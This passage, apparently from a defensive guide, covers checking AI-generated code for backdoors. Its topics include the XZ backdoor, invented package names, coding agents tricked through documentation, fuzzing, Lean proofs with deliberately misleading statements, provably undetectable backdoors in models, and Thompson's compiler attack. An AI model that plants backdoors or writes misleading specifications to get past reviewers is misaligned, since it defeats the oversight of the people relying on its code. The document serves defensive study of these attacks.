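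Running time, one of the side effects in the table, exposed one of the best-known backdoors in open-source software. The backdoor was in XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in many Linux systems. In March 2024, the developer Andres Freund was investigating odd symptoms on machines running a pre-release version of Debian, a popular Linux system. Remote logins were using a lot of processor time, and a tool for finding memory errors was reporting some. He timed a login attempt with a nonexistent user name, which the system refused in 0.299 seconds with the old XZ library and 0.807 seconds with the new one.

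Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the delay to a backdoor in the official releases of XZ, though he had first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. The backdoor interfered with the part of the login program that checks users' keys. One portion was only in the release files that people download, so a reviewer who read every line in the project's public repository would not have seen it. Most of the backdoor was in the repository, in unreadable form, inside files that were labelled as test data but that no test used in the first affected release.

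The login program, OpenSSH, doesn't use XZ directly, but Debian and several other systems had modified it to report its status to another program through a library that loaded XZ. Solar Designer (2024), in a later message also titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that within weeks OpenSSH's developers had written the status feature without the library. This applies the principle of least privilege to dependencies, because code that a program never loads cannot interfere with it.

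Luck played a large part in the discovery. Freund wasn't auditing XZ and says he is not a security researcher. If the backdoor had added ten milliseconds instead of 500, it might have spread from pre-release systems to ordinary ones before anybody noticed. The slowdown also disappeared when he started the login service by hand instead of in the usual way, so a reviewer should run a program the way it will run in real use.

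Teams can look for smaller delays by averaging repeated runs. If single runs of the export script vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 0.01 seconds. If the averages for two versions differ by about 0.03 seconds, the difference is worth explaining. The explanation will usually be innocent, such as a slower way of writing spreadsheets.

### Checking where a package came from

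XZ reached its users as a dependency, ready-made code that other software relies on. The unknown package in the export script is also a dependency, and a model chose it.

#### Names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for somebody to install the package, a practice known as slopsquatting. *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) found invented names in 5.2% of the package recommendations from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source ones. The researchers also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those runs, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker can therefore predict many of the names, and getting the same answer twice is little evidence that a package is real.

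Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with five newer models and 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and all five models had 104 invented names in common. Weaker models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. That fell to 11.5% when the researchers added retrieved information to the prompt.

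Attackers seem to have used few of these names so far. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data, people registered 25 within about six months, and one of those packages is known to have contained malware. If every invented name were equally likely to be registered, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a package registered under an invented name. Some of these registrations may come from researchers or defenders. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the collections removed it. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

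Looking up whether the package exists is the standard precaution, but it fails once somebody has registered the name. It also fails when a model confuses one real package with another. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package exists, but it formats text tables and had its last release in 2012, and the right one is "tabula-py". Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, follow the lookup with a classifier that judges a package by its name and its details in the package registry. A person can make a similar judgment by checking the package's age, its maintainer, and whether the wanted tool's official documentation names it.

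Documentation can be wrong too. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers registered a package name that a company's documentation mentioned but nobody owned. In less than an hour, a large company's coding agent had contacted their server.

#### Pinned versions, signatures and build records

Once a team has chosen a package, it can pin the package by recording the exact version and a checksum of the file. The installer then rejects any file that doesn't match. Pinning protects against a harmful update, but if the first version was harmful, the team will keep installing it. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone changes the pin. Package makers can publish additional evidence of where a file came from.

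| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pin with a checksum | The file is the one the team chose earlier | Whether that file was harmless |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved the file | Whether the holder is honest and still controls the key |
| Build record, or attestation | Which source code and build system produced the file | Whether the source and the build system are sound |
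| Software bill of materials | Which components the file contains | Whether any of them is harmful |

A signature would have been little help with XZ, where Freund thought the person who committed the changes was probably involved. Malicious files can also carry valid build records. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools. The attackers released 84 malicious files through the project's own build system, with cryptographically valid build records. SLSA, which sets a standard for such records, says the build system did not meet the standard's isolation requirements. But a user who checked only whether the records were valid would still have accepted the files. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that these records are "not a guarantee that an artifact is secure".

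Systems for publishing packages can also have faults. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports a security company's finding about npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. These checks still make some attacks harder, and build records can help investigators afterwards.

#### Whether assistants look at the evidence

Shan tested whether coding assistants check signatures and build records when they install packages. Before the first trial, Shan deposited the full plan, including the hypothesis and scoring rules, so that the results couldn't influence the choice of analysis. For each of six real research-software projects, Shan made an unmodified copy and eight others, most of them with added trust signals, such as a component list, a signature, a build record or a statement of the project's official channels. Some copies carried a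 signature or build record from the wrong issuer. Three models were told to install the software, with and without a step that required approval of each command.

The assistant opened a trust signal before installing in 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%). Three of those sessions ended before any installation. No assistant ran a command to check a signature or build record in any trial, so forged signals fared no differently from valid ones. No assistant opened anything that counted as a signal in the 384 trials with the unmodified copies.

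All nine cases came from Claude Sonnet 5, which opened a signal in 2.5% of its trials. In a smaller supplement, the more capable Claude Fable 5 opened none in 50 trials, which cost about $1 each. The approval step made no visible difference, but a script approved all 4,498 requests, so the study doesn't show what a careful person would have done with them.

The experiment covers only six projects and one fixed prompt for each way of running the assistant. The assistants had no internet access, so they couldn't consult public records of signatures, and Shan had created the added signatures for the study. Assistants might check more if they had better access or were explicitly told to verify. But a user who only asks for an installation should assume the assistant checked nothing. Shan concludes that verification belongs in the program that runs the assistant. For the export script, the company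 can have its installer compare the package's checksum and signature with approved values, stop if they differ, and log the result.

### Triggers that tests miss

Even a package from a known maker may contain a hidden trigger. As with accidental faults, if each random test has probability q of activating the trigger, n tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If the export script's 12 tests were random and q were 1/10,000, they would miss the trigger 99.9% of the time. Ten thousand random tests would still miss it about 37% of the time.

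If the trigger is a secret 64-bit value, a tester trying a million random values a second would need roughly 400,000 years for an even chance of hitting it.

Coverage measurement shows which lines the tests have run. If the 12 tests run 185 of the script's 200 lines, the reviewer knows which 15 to read again, and a condition that no test has satisfied will be among them or just before them. Tests can run every line and still miss a problem that occurs only with certain data. For example, a line that copies a customer's name into a file name runs in every test, but it causes trouble only when the customer's name contains a character that file names can't have.

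Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of varied inputs. Many fuzzers use coverage as a guide. They change an input slightly, run the program, and keep the new input if it reaches code that earlier inputs didn't. They then make further changes to the inputs they kept, so they can reach deeper code gradually instead of having to produce a complete input at once.

This can make a large difference when the code checks for a fixed value. If a program compares eight bytes in one step, it behaves the same whether seven of them are right or none are. Newer fuzzers can split the comparison into eight, so that each correct byte counts as progress. Finding the bytes one at a time takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses.

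Most fuzzers look for crashes, and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one, so a fuzzer can trigger a backdoor without detecting it. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) detects backdoors by comparing how a program behaves on similar inputs. The tool first fuzzes the program for a minute and stores inputs that take different paths through the code. It then fuzzes for hours, matches each new input with the stored one whose path is most similar, and compares the kinds of system call the two produce. Wrong passwords, for example, should all lead to an error message. If one of them starts a new program instead, ROSA reports it.

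Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven from real incidents and ten planted for the experiment. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average. A person had to examine about seven reports per run, which took roughly two minutes each. An older tool that searches programs for suspicious fixed text found four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to examine.

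ROSA recognised the backdoor whenever the fuzzer triggered it, which never happened in the 24 failed runs. Ten of those failures came from a single router program, where the standard starting inputs never led to the backdoor. With starting inputs aimed at the web addresses that the program reads, ROSA succeeded in seven runs out of ten. A reviewer who knows which inputs an outsider controls can therefore make detection much more likely.

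The researchers left the XZ backdoor out of their test because only someone who holds the attacker's private key can trigger it, and no fuzzer can guess that key in a reasonable time. The 2,048 guesses are enough only when the program directly compares the input with the value.

For the export script, the reviewer can run a fuzzer overnight with varied customer names, dates and settings, and use the list of permitted effects to decide which runs to examine. Running the same inputs through an independently written version would also expose differences in the exported file. If the package contains a trigger that none of these inputs sets off, the blocked network will still stop it from sending out the customer records.

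## Proving what the code can and cannot do

Fuzzing the export script overnight leaves almost every possible input untried, but a mathematical proof about the code can cover every input. Computer scientists call this formal verification when a computer checks the proof.

### Specification, proof and checker

Proving a program correct starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do for every allowed input. The proof then shows that the program meets the specification, in steps that each apply a single rule of logic. A fairly small program called a proof checker checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check such a proof by hand, but the number of steps makes a computer necessary.

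Checking a proof takes no ingenuity, even though finding it may take a great deal. A sound checker never accepts a proof of something false. If it accepts a proof that the code has some property, the code has that property, even if the author is careless, dishonest or a model with poisoned training. The author's motives then matter only for what the specification leaves out.

Most of the examples below use Lean, a proof system that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales calls it the most popular proof system among mathematicians. Lean is also a programming language, so one file can contain both a program and the proof about it. Lean's proof checker is called the kernel.

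### A correct sorter that leaks

Consider a function that sorts a list of numbers. A first attempt at a specification might require only that the output be in order, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that. The output must also be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items, each the same number of times. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, give this as the standard specification:

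for every list L, sort(L) is ordered and is a permutation of L

Suppose the program sets the first item aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts the item it set aside before the first one that is at least as large. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already sorted. If the program correctly sorts every list of n items, then given n + 1 items, it correctly sorts the n left after setting one aside. Everything before the insertion point is smaller than the inserted item and everything after it is at least as large, so the result is ordered. Insertion adds one item and loses none, so the result is a permutation of the original list. The program therefore correctly sorts lists of n + 1 items, and by induction lists of any length.

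Suppose the sorter also sends a copy of each list to an outside address. Its output is still an ordered permutation of the input, so the proof still holds. The specification needs another rule that the program writes no files, starts no other programs and opens no connections.

In Lean, a reviewer can often tell whether a function uses the network by reading the type in its declaration. A function that uses the network has a different type from one that only turns a list into another list. This check can fail because programmers can have the compiler substitute outside code for a Lean function. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that anyone relying on the compiled result then has to trust that the substitute does the same thing. A reviewer should search for such substitutions.

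### Noninterference

A ban on all effects would stop the export script from doing its job, since it has to read a database and write a file. It needs a rule about what outsiders can learn. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the standard rule, noninterference, in 1982. The reviewer divides the inputs into secret and public ones and decides which outputs an outsider could see. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for every public input x and any two secret inputs s and t,

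public output of P(x, s) = public output of P(x, t)

Two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same from outside, so an outsider learns nothing about the secrets.

For the export script, the customer records and the database password are secret, and the message to the outside address is a public output. A message containing only a fixed label passes. A message containing the row count fails, because a database with 301 customers produces a different message from one with 300. If the company decides that the count isn't sensitive, it can class the count as public, and the rule then compares only databases with the same number of customers. Staff name files after customers, so a label taken from the file name can leak a customer's name. The rule catches this only if the reviewer remembered the naming habit and classed the file name as secret.

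A reviewer can test the rule by running the script on two invented databases and comparing the captured messages. Different messages prove a leak, but identical messages don't rule out a leak with another pair of databases, so guaranteeing that the script follows the rule requires a proof.

The usual definition of noninterference compares only outputs, so it doesn't cover timing. If the script sends the same message after every export, an outsider who knows when it starts can estimate the number of customers from the delay. Memory use, power consumption and whether the program finishes can also leak information, unless the definition treats them as public outputs. Noninterference also concerns only secrets, so a program that deletes every file it can reach, whatever the files contain, may satisfy it.

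### What Rice's theorem rules out

No scanner can take any program and always answer correctly whether it leaks. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide it correctly for all programs.

The same reasoning works for leaks. Suppose a perfect leak detector existed. For any program M without network access, we could write a new program that runs M and then sends out the customer records. The new program leaks exactly when M finishes, so the detector could tell, for every such M, whether it finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

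But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that always answers and is always right. People can still prove that a particular sorter is correct, and a scanner can still catch every leak if it's allowed to reject some harmless programs or answer "don't know". A company can use this by requiring a proof with every program. This leaves the hard part, writing the proof, to the program's author, but the company will turn away some harmless programs whose authors couldn't prove them harmless.

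### Wrong and empty specifications

A proof checker can check a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches what somebody meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious Lean version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false.

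That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement with a sound checker. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous because the statement can still be proved. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a version of "every prime above 2 is odd" with the added assumption that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is true but applies to nothing. Software specifications can be empty in the same way, for example when a guarantee covers only customers who left before they joined.

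Someone could deliberately write a formal statement that differs from the claim it appears to express. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This version counted the primes 3 and 3 as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement was true. Trying the number 20 was enough to reveal the problem, since 3 + 3 is not 20.

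### Axioms, checkers and compilers

An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Lean lets users add their own axioms, including false ones, which may let them prove anything. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unwritten parts of a proof. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list should contain no axioms except Lean's three standard ones.

The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks when a proof's author might be trying to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. Building a Lean project can run arbitrary code, so the reviewer should build it in an isolated environment. For the strongest check, the reviewer writes the statement in a separate trusted file and runs a tool called Comparator. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool confirms that the submitted proof proves that same statement,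 uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check.

| Check | What it can catch | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | An incomplete proof in this file | Gaps or axioms in other files |
| List of axioms | Placeholders and added axioms | Code that bypasses the kernel |
| Replay of the stored proofs | Simple ways of bypassing the kernel | Doctored files or a compromised machine |
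| Comparator | A proof of a different statement | A kernel bug, or a faulty statement in the trusted file |
| A second, independent kernel | A bug in only one kernel | A faulty statement |

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried such checks on seven tiny files that all compiled. Five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in one, 1 counted as a prime number. The axiom checks caught two of these six, and replaying the proof caught another. The other three passed every automatic check, including a second kernel, and only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

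Kernels can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof depended on two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

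In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted the value of independent checkers because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's objection, but the mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't show that a second checker has ever stopped a false proof in ordinary use.

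Lean has since added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory it relies on is consistent. A fault could remain in the compiler or in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses when it runs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. The two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

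In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. For now, a misleading theorem statement is probably a greater risk to a reviewer than a broken kernel.

Compilers also matter for ordinary verified programs, because a proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully. An altered compiler could insert a backdoor that the proof doesn't cover. Code outside a proof can also contain accidental bugs. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs in Lean. The fuzzer found a memory error in Lean's runtime and a way to crash the program's archive reader, which used a file size written in the archive without checking it. Neither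 bug contradicted a proof, because the proofs didn't cover the runtime and nobody had specified how the archive reader should handle a false size.

### Backdoors in the model itself

A proof about a program is especially valuable because nobody can promise to find every backdoor in the model that wrote it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two results about this.

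The first covers testers who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor so that no such tester can find, in a feasible amount of time, even one input on which the altered and original models differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe.

The second result covers testers who can also read the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that these testers still can't tell a clean model from an altered one, but only for certain simple kinds of model. The proof relies on the assumptions that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm and that the dishonest trainer controls the random numbers used in training.

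Neither result is evidence that any existing language model has a backdoor, and the second doesn't cover large language models. The first does mean that passing tests can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor. But a checked proof that a sorter opens no connections remains valid even if the model that wrote the sorter has a backdoor.

### Verified code from models

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Arnania and colleagues note that writing the specification is often at least as hard as writing the program, and the proofs took even longer. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

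*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. The success rate depended heavily on the programming language.

| Language | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dafny, which was designed for verified programs | 82.2% |
| Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs | 44.2% |
| Lean | 26.8% |

Rust programs are harder to verify because their numbers have a limited size, so a proof has to rule out overflow. The researchers think the models did worse in Lean because most of their Lean training data was mathematics rather than software. The models also received the state of their proof only five times per task, while a person writing Lean sees it continuously. On a new set of Lean tasks based on the numerical library NumPy, all the models together solved only 7.6%.

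Those models are now more than a year old, and later projects are far larger. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Agents tested each Lean copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about it. A function counted only after a second agent had reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these described faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

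The count of accepted functions isn't a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 2025 benchmark. The proofs apply to the Lean copies, not the C code that people run. Only tests connect the two, so the C code could still contain a trigger that the tests missed.

A company can benefit from verifying only part of a program. In the export script, it could put the conversion of customer records to text in one small function and ask a model to write that function in Lean. The proof would show that the output has one row for each active customer and contains only the requested columns. If a plain text format is enough, the company can then drop the unknown package. Someone would still need to read the code that reads the database and writes the file, and the company would still need to restrict what that code can access.

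Reservoir's *SafeVerify* checks code from an untrusted author by comparing submitted Lean programs and proofs with a specification written beforehand and looking for added axioms.

### Two mathematical results of 2026

People can accept two AI results in mathematics from 2026 without trusting the model. One of them, on the Jacobian conjecture, takes almost no special tools to check. The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first one.

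By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Without knowing how the model found the polynomials, a reader can calculate that the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and check that the function sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse.

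Reviewers can sometimes use the same approach on software by checking each answer instead of the program. A short routine can confirm after every run that a list is ordered and contains the original items, even if nobody understands the sorter that produced it. The routine doesn't check whether the sorter had side effects.

The other result does need a proof checker. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ operations. The smallest possible exponent is called ω, and decades of work had lowered the known upper limit to about 2.37. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4. No short calculation can confirm this, because the proof has to exclude every faster method, including ones nobody has thought of.

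OpenAI also formalised the result in Lean. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the file containing the formal statement as short and readable, although OpenAI's paper has 111 pages. On December 5, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported that the 257,771 lines behind the theorem had been independently rebuilt. Two kernels accepted them, with only the three standard axioms. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the faster method for human readers, so people can follow that half of the result without Lean.

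### Comparing the formal statement with the prose

A reader who accepts a checked proof still has to confirm what it proves. It helps to translate the formal statement into ordinary language before rereading the paper's version, because a reader who expects a certain meaning may overlook a difference. The reader then checks whether the two cover the same kinds of object, make the same assumptions and reach the same conclusion.

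For the matrix result, the formal statement breaks down like this, following Maier's description:

| Part of the statement | In the Lean file | Compared with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a method | A fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications | The paper also allows division |
| Cost | One unit for each operation | Equivalent for finding the exponent |
| Correct output | Exactly the matrix product | The same |
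| Numbers covered | Every field, meaning every system with ordinary arithmetic | The same |
| Conclusion | ω = 9/4 | The paper also gives a minimum cost for each size of matrix |

Leaving out division hardly affects the exponent, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that methods over infinite fields can avoid it. The Lean proof doesn't cover the paper's separate claim about the minimum number of operations for each size.

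Next, the reader has to follow every definition the statement uses. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, reduces this work because its maintainers check the definitions. Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that Mathlib also contains checked statements of several famous theorems that readers can compare against. New definitions need more care. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

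Xena considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that those definitions are right. This is reasonable for accidental errors, since a wrong definition would probably make such a delicate theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof is much weaker evidence against deliberate errors, because someone choosing an error would choose one that made the theorem easier to prove.

Small examples can expose both kinds of error. A reader can evaluate the statement at 0, 1 and some number with a known answer, such as 20 in the false Goldbach proof. The reader should also find at least one case that meets all the assumptions. Go Check Yourself found such a case for a related theorem about the minimum size of circuits that detect repeated items in a list. It constructed one of these circuits and proved that it works, which shows that the theorem describes circuits that exist.

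The reader can then put the approved statement into Comparator's trusted file and run the check. They should then mark which of the paper's claims the statement covers. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

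Even when the statements match, the written argument may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until the checker accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match the written one. A reader who wants only the theorem can rely on the Lean version, but anyone who plans to reuse a step from the written proof has to check that step separately.

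## Making the same thing again by an independent route

Code reviews and proofs both rely on the compiler, the program that turns source code into a file the computer can execute. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how he had made a compiler add a backdoor at this step.

### Thompson's compiler

The Unix developers wrote their C compiler in C and used each version to compile the next. A compiler can therefore contain information that no longer appears in its source code. Thompson's harmless example is adding a symbol for the vertical tab, a character that computers store as the number 11. A programmer writes the number into the compiler's source and compiles it once. The new compiler translates the symbol as 11, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Every later version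 will still translate the symbol as 11.

Thompson hid a backdoor in the same way:

1. He altered the compiler's source so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept an extra password that he knew.
2. He added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both alterations back in.
3. He compiled this source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
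4. He deleted both alterations from the source.

A reviewer could then read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler without finding the backdoor. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source would reproduce the backdoor. The alterations were still in the executable file, where an accident could expose them. In *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi relays an account that somebody noticed them because a bug in the backdoor made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

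### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler developed a test for such compilers in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), based on an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The test uses the suspect compiler's executable file (A), the source code it supposedly came from (S), and a second compiler of separate origin (T).

| Step | Compiler | Compiles | Result | Must the result match A bit for bit? |
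|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | A | S | A new copy of A | Yes |
| Stage 1 | T | S | B | No |
| Stage 2 | B | S | C | Yes |

The self-check shows that A can reproduce itself. Without this check, a later mismatch would be hard to interpret. But a compiler with a backdoor that copies itself exactly would also pass.

The files A and B normally differ because T chooses different machine instructions for the same source. But if T translated S correctly, B does the same job as an untampered A, so when B compiles S, its output C should be exactly the file an untampered A would produce. If A contains something that isn't in S, C will lack it, and C and A will differ.

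A match proves that A does what S describes, so a reviewer who reads S learns what the compiler really does. It doesn't prove that S is harmless, since a backdoor written openly in S would appear in both files. The proof also rests on several assumptions:

- T translates S correctly and has no alteration that affects S in the same way as one in A. T can be slow, or even malicious in other respects.
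- Compiling the same source twice gives the same file.
- The machine that compares the files reports the result honestly.
- A really was its own parent. If another compiler built A, the reviewer first compiles that compiler's source with T.

The last case comes from Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), which also gives a formal proof. Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A mismatch doesn't prove malice, because a date stored in the file or an ordinary bug can also cause one. The method can therefore also find compiler defects.

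### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

The same comparison works for other software if its build is reproducible, meaning anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Many builds aren't reproducible, because they record the date or a folder name, or combine files in an unpredictable order. Once developers remove these sources of variation, several people can rebuild the export script's unknown package and compare checksums. If an attacker tampered with only one of their machines, the file from that machine would not match the others.

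People who rebuild the package with the same altered compiler all get the same altered file. They can also start from the wrong source. A rebuild from the official XZ release files would have reproduced the backdoor, while one from the public repository would have lacked part of it.

Bootstrappable builds reduce reliance on an existing compiler. Developers start with a program small enough for a person to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeat this until they have built a modern compiler. The GNU Guix project announced in 2023 that it could start from a 357-byte program, although it still needed an existing operating system to run the process.

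### Comparing behaviour instead of files

Two models given the same request almost never write identical files. The request leaves open the names, the order of the steps and often the whole method, and models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) scored the similarity of programs for the same task, with identical programs scoring 1. C++ programs averaged 0.55 when they came from different models and only 0.76 when they came from the same model.

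A reviewer therefore has to compare what the programs do, which is called differential testing. For the export script, the reviewer can give the original request to another company's model in a new session, without the first script or the documents the first agent read, because a document that steered the first agent could steer the second one too. Alternatively, a colleague could write the second version, or the reviewer could use an older export program if one still exists.

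The reviewer runs both versions in an isolated environment on several thousand invented databases, including some with odd names, empty fields or no customers, and compares the exported files and side effects. Sorting the rows into a standard order first keeps harmless differences from hiding the others.

Every remaining difference needs an explanation. One version may be wrong, or the request may have been ambiguous, for example about whether to include closed accounts. The message to the outside address would stand out, because a second model is unlikely to add the same one unless both copied it from the same tutorial.

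This evidence is weaker than a match in Wheeler's test, which shows that two files are identical and so behave the same on every input. Comparing behaviour covers only the inputs tried, so it misses anything triggered only by other inputs. The two versions can also give the same wrong answer.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers had hoped that the versions would seldom share mistakes. If the versions fail independently and each fails on one in 1,000 inputs, two particular versions will both fail on only one input in a million.

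*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The organisers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

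The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Programs from different universities also shared failures, so common teaching doesn't explain all of them. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others, so people who never communicate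 will still tend to fail on the same ones.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little work experience. Almeida and colleagues note that Cai and colleagues later found far fewer shared failures with better-trained programmers and a stable specification. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The two had originally concluded that several versions may still help, but that the benefit may be smaller than the theory of independent failures predicts.

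### How much a shared error costs

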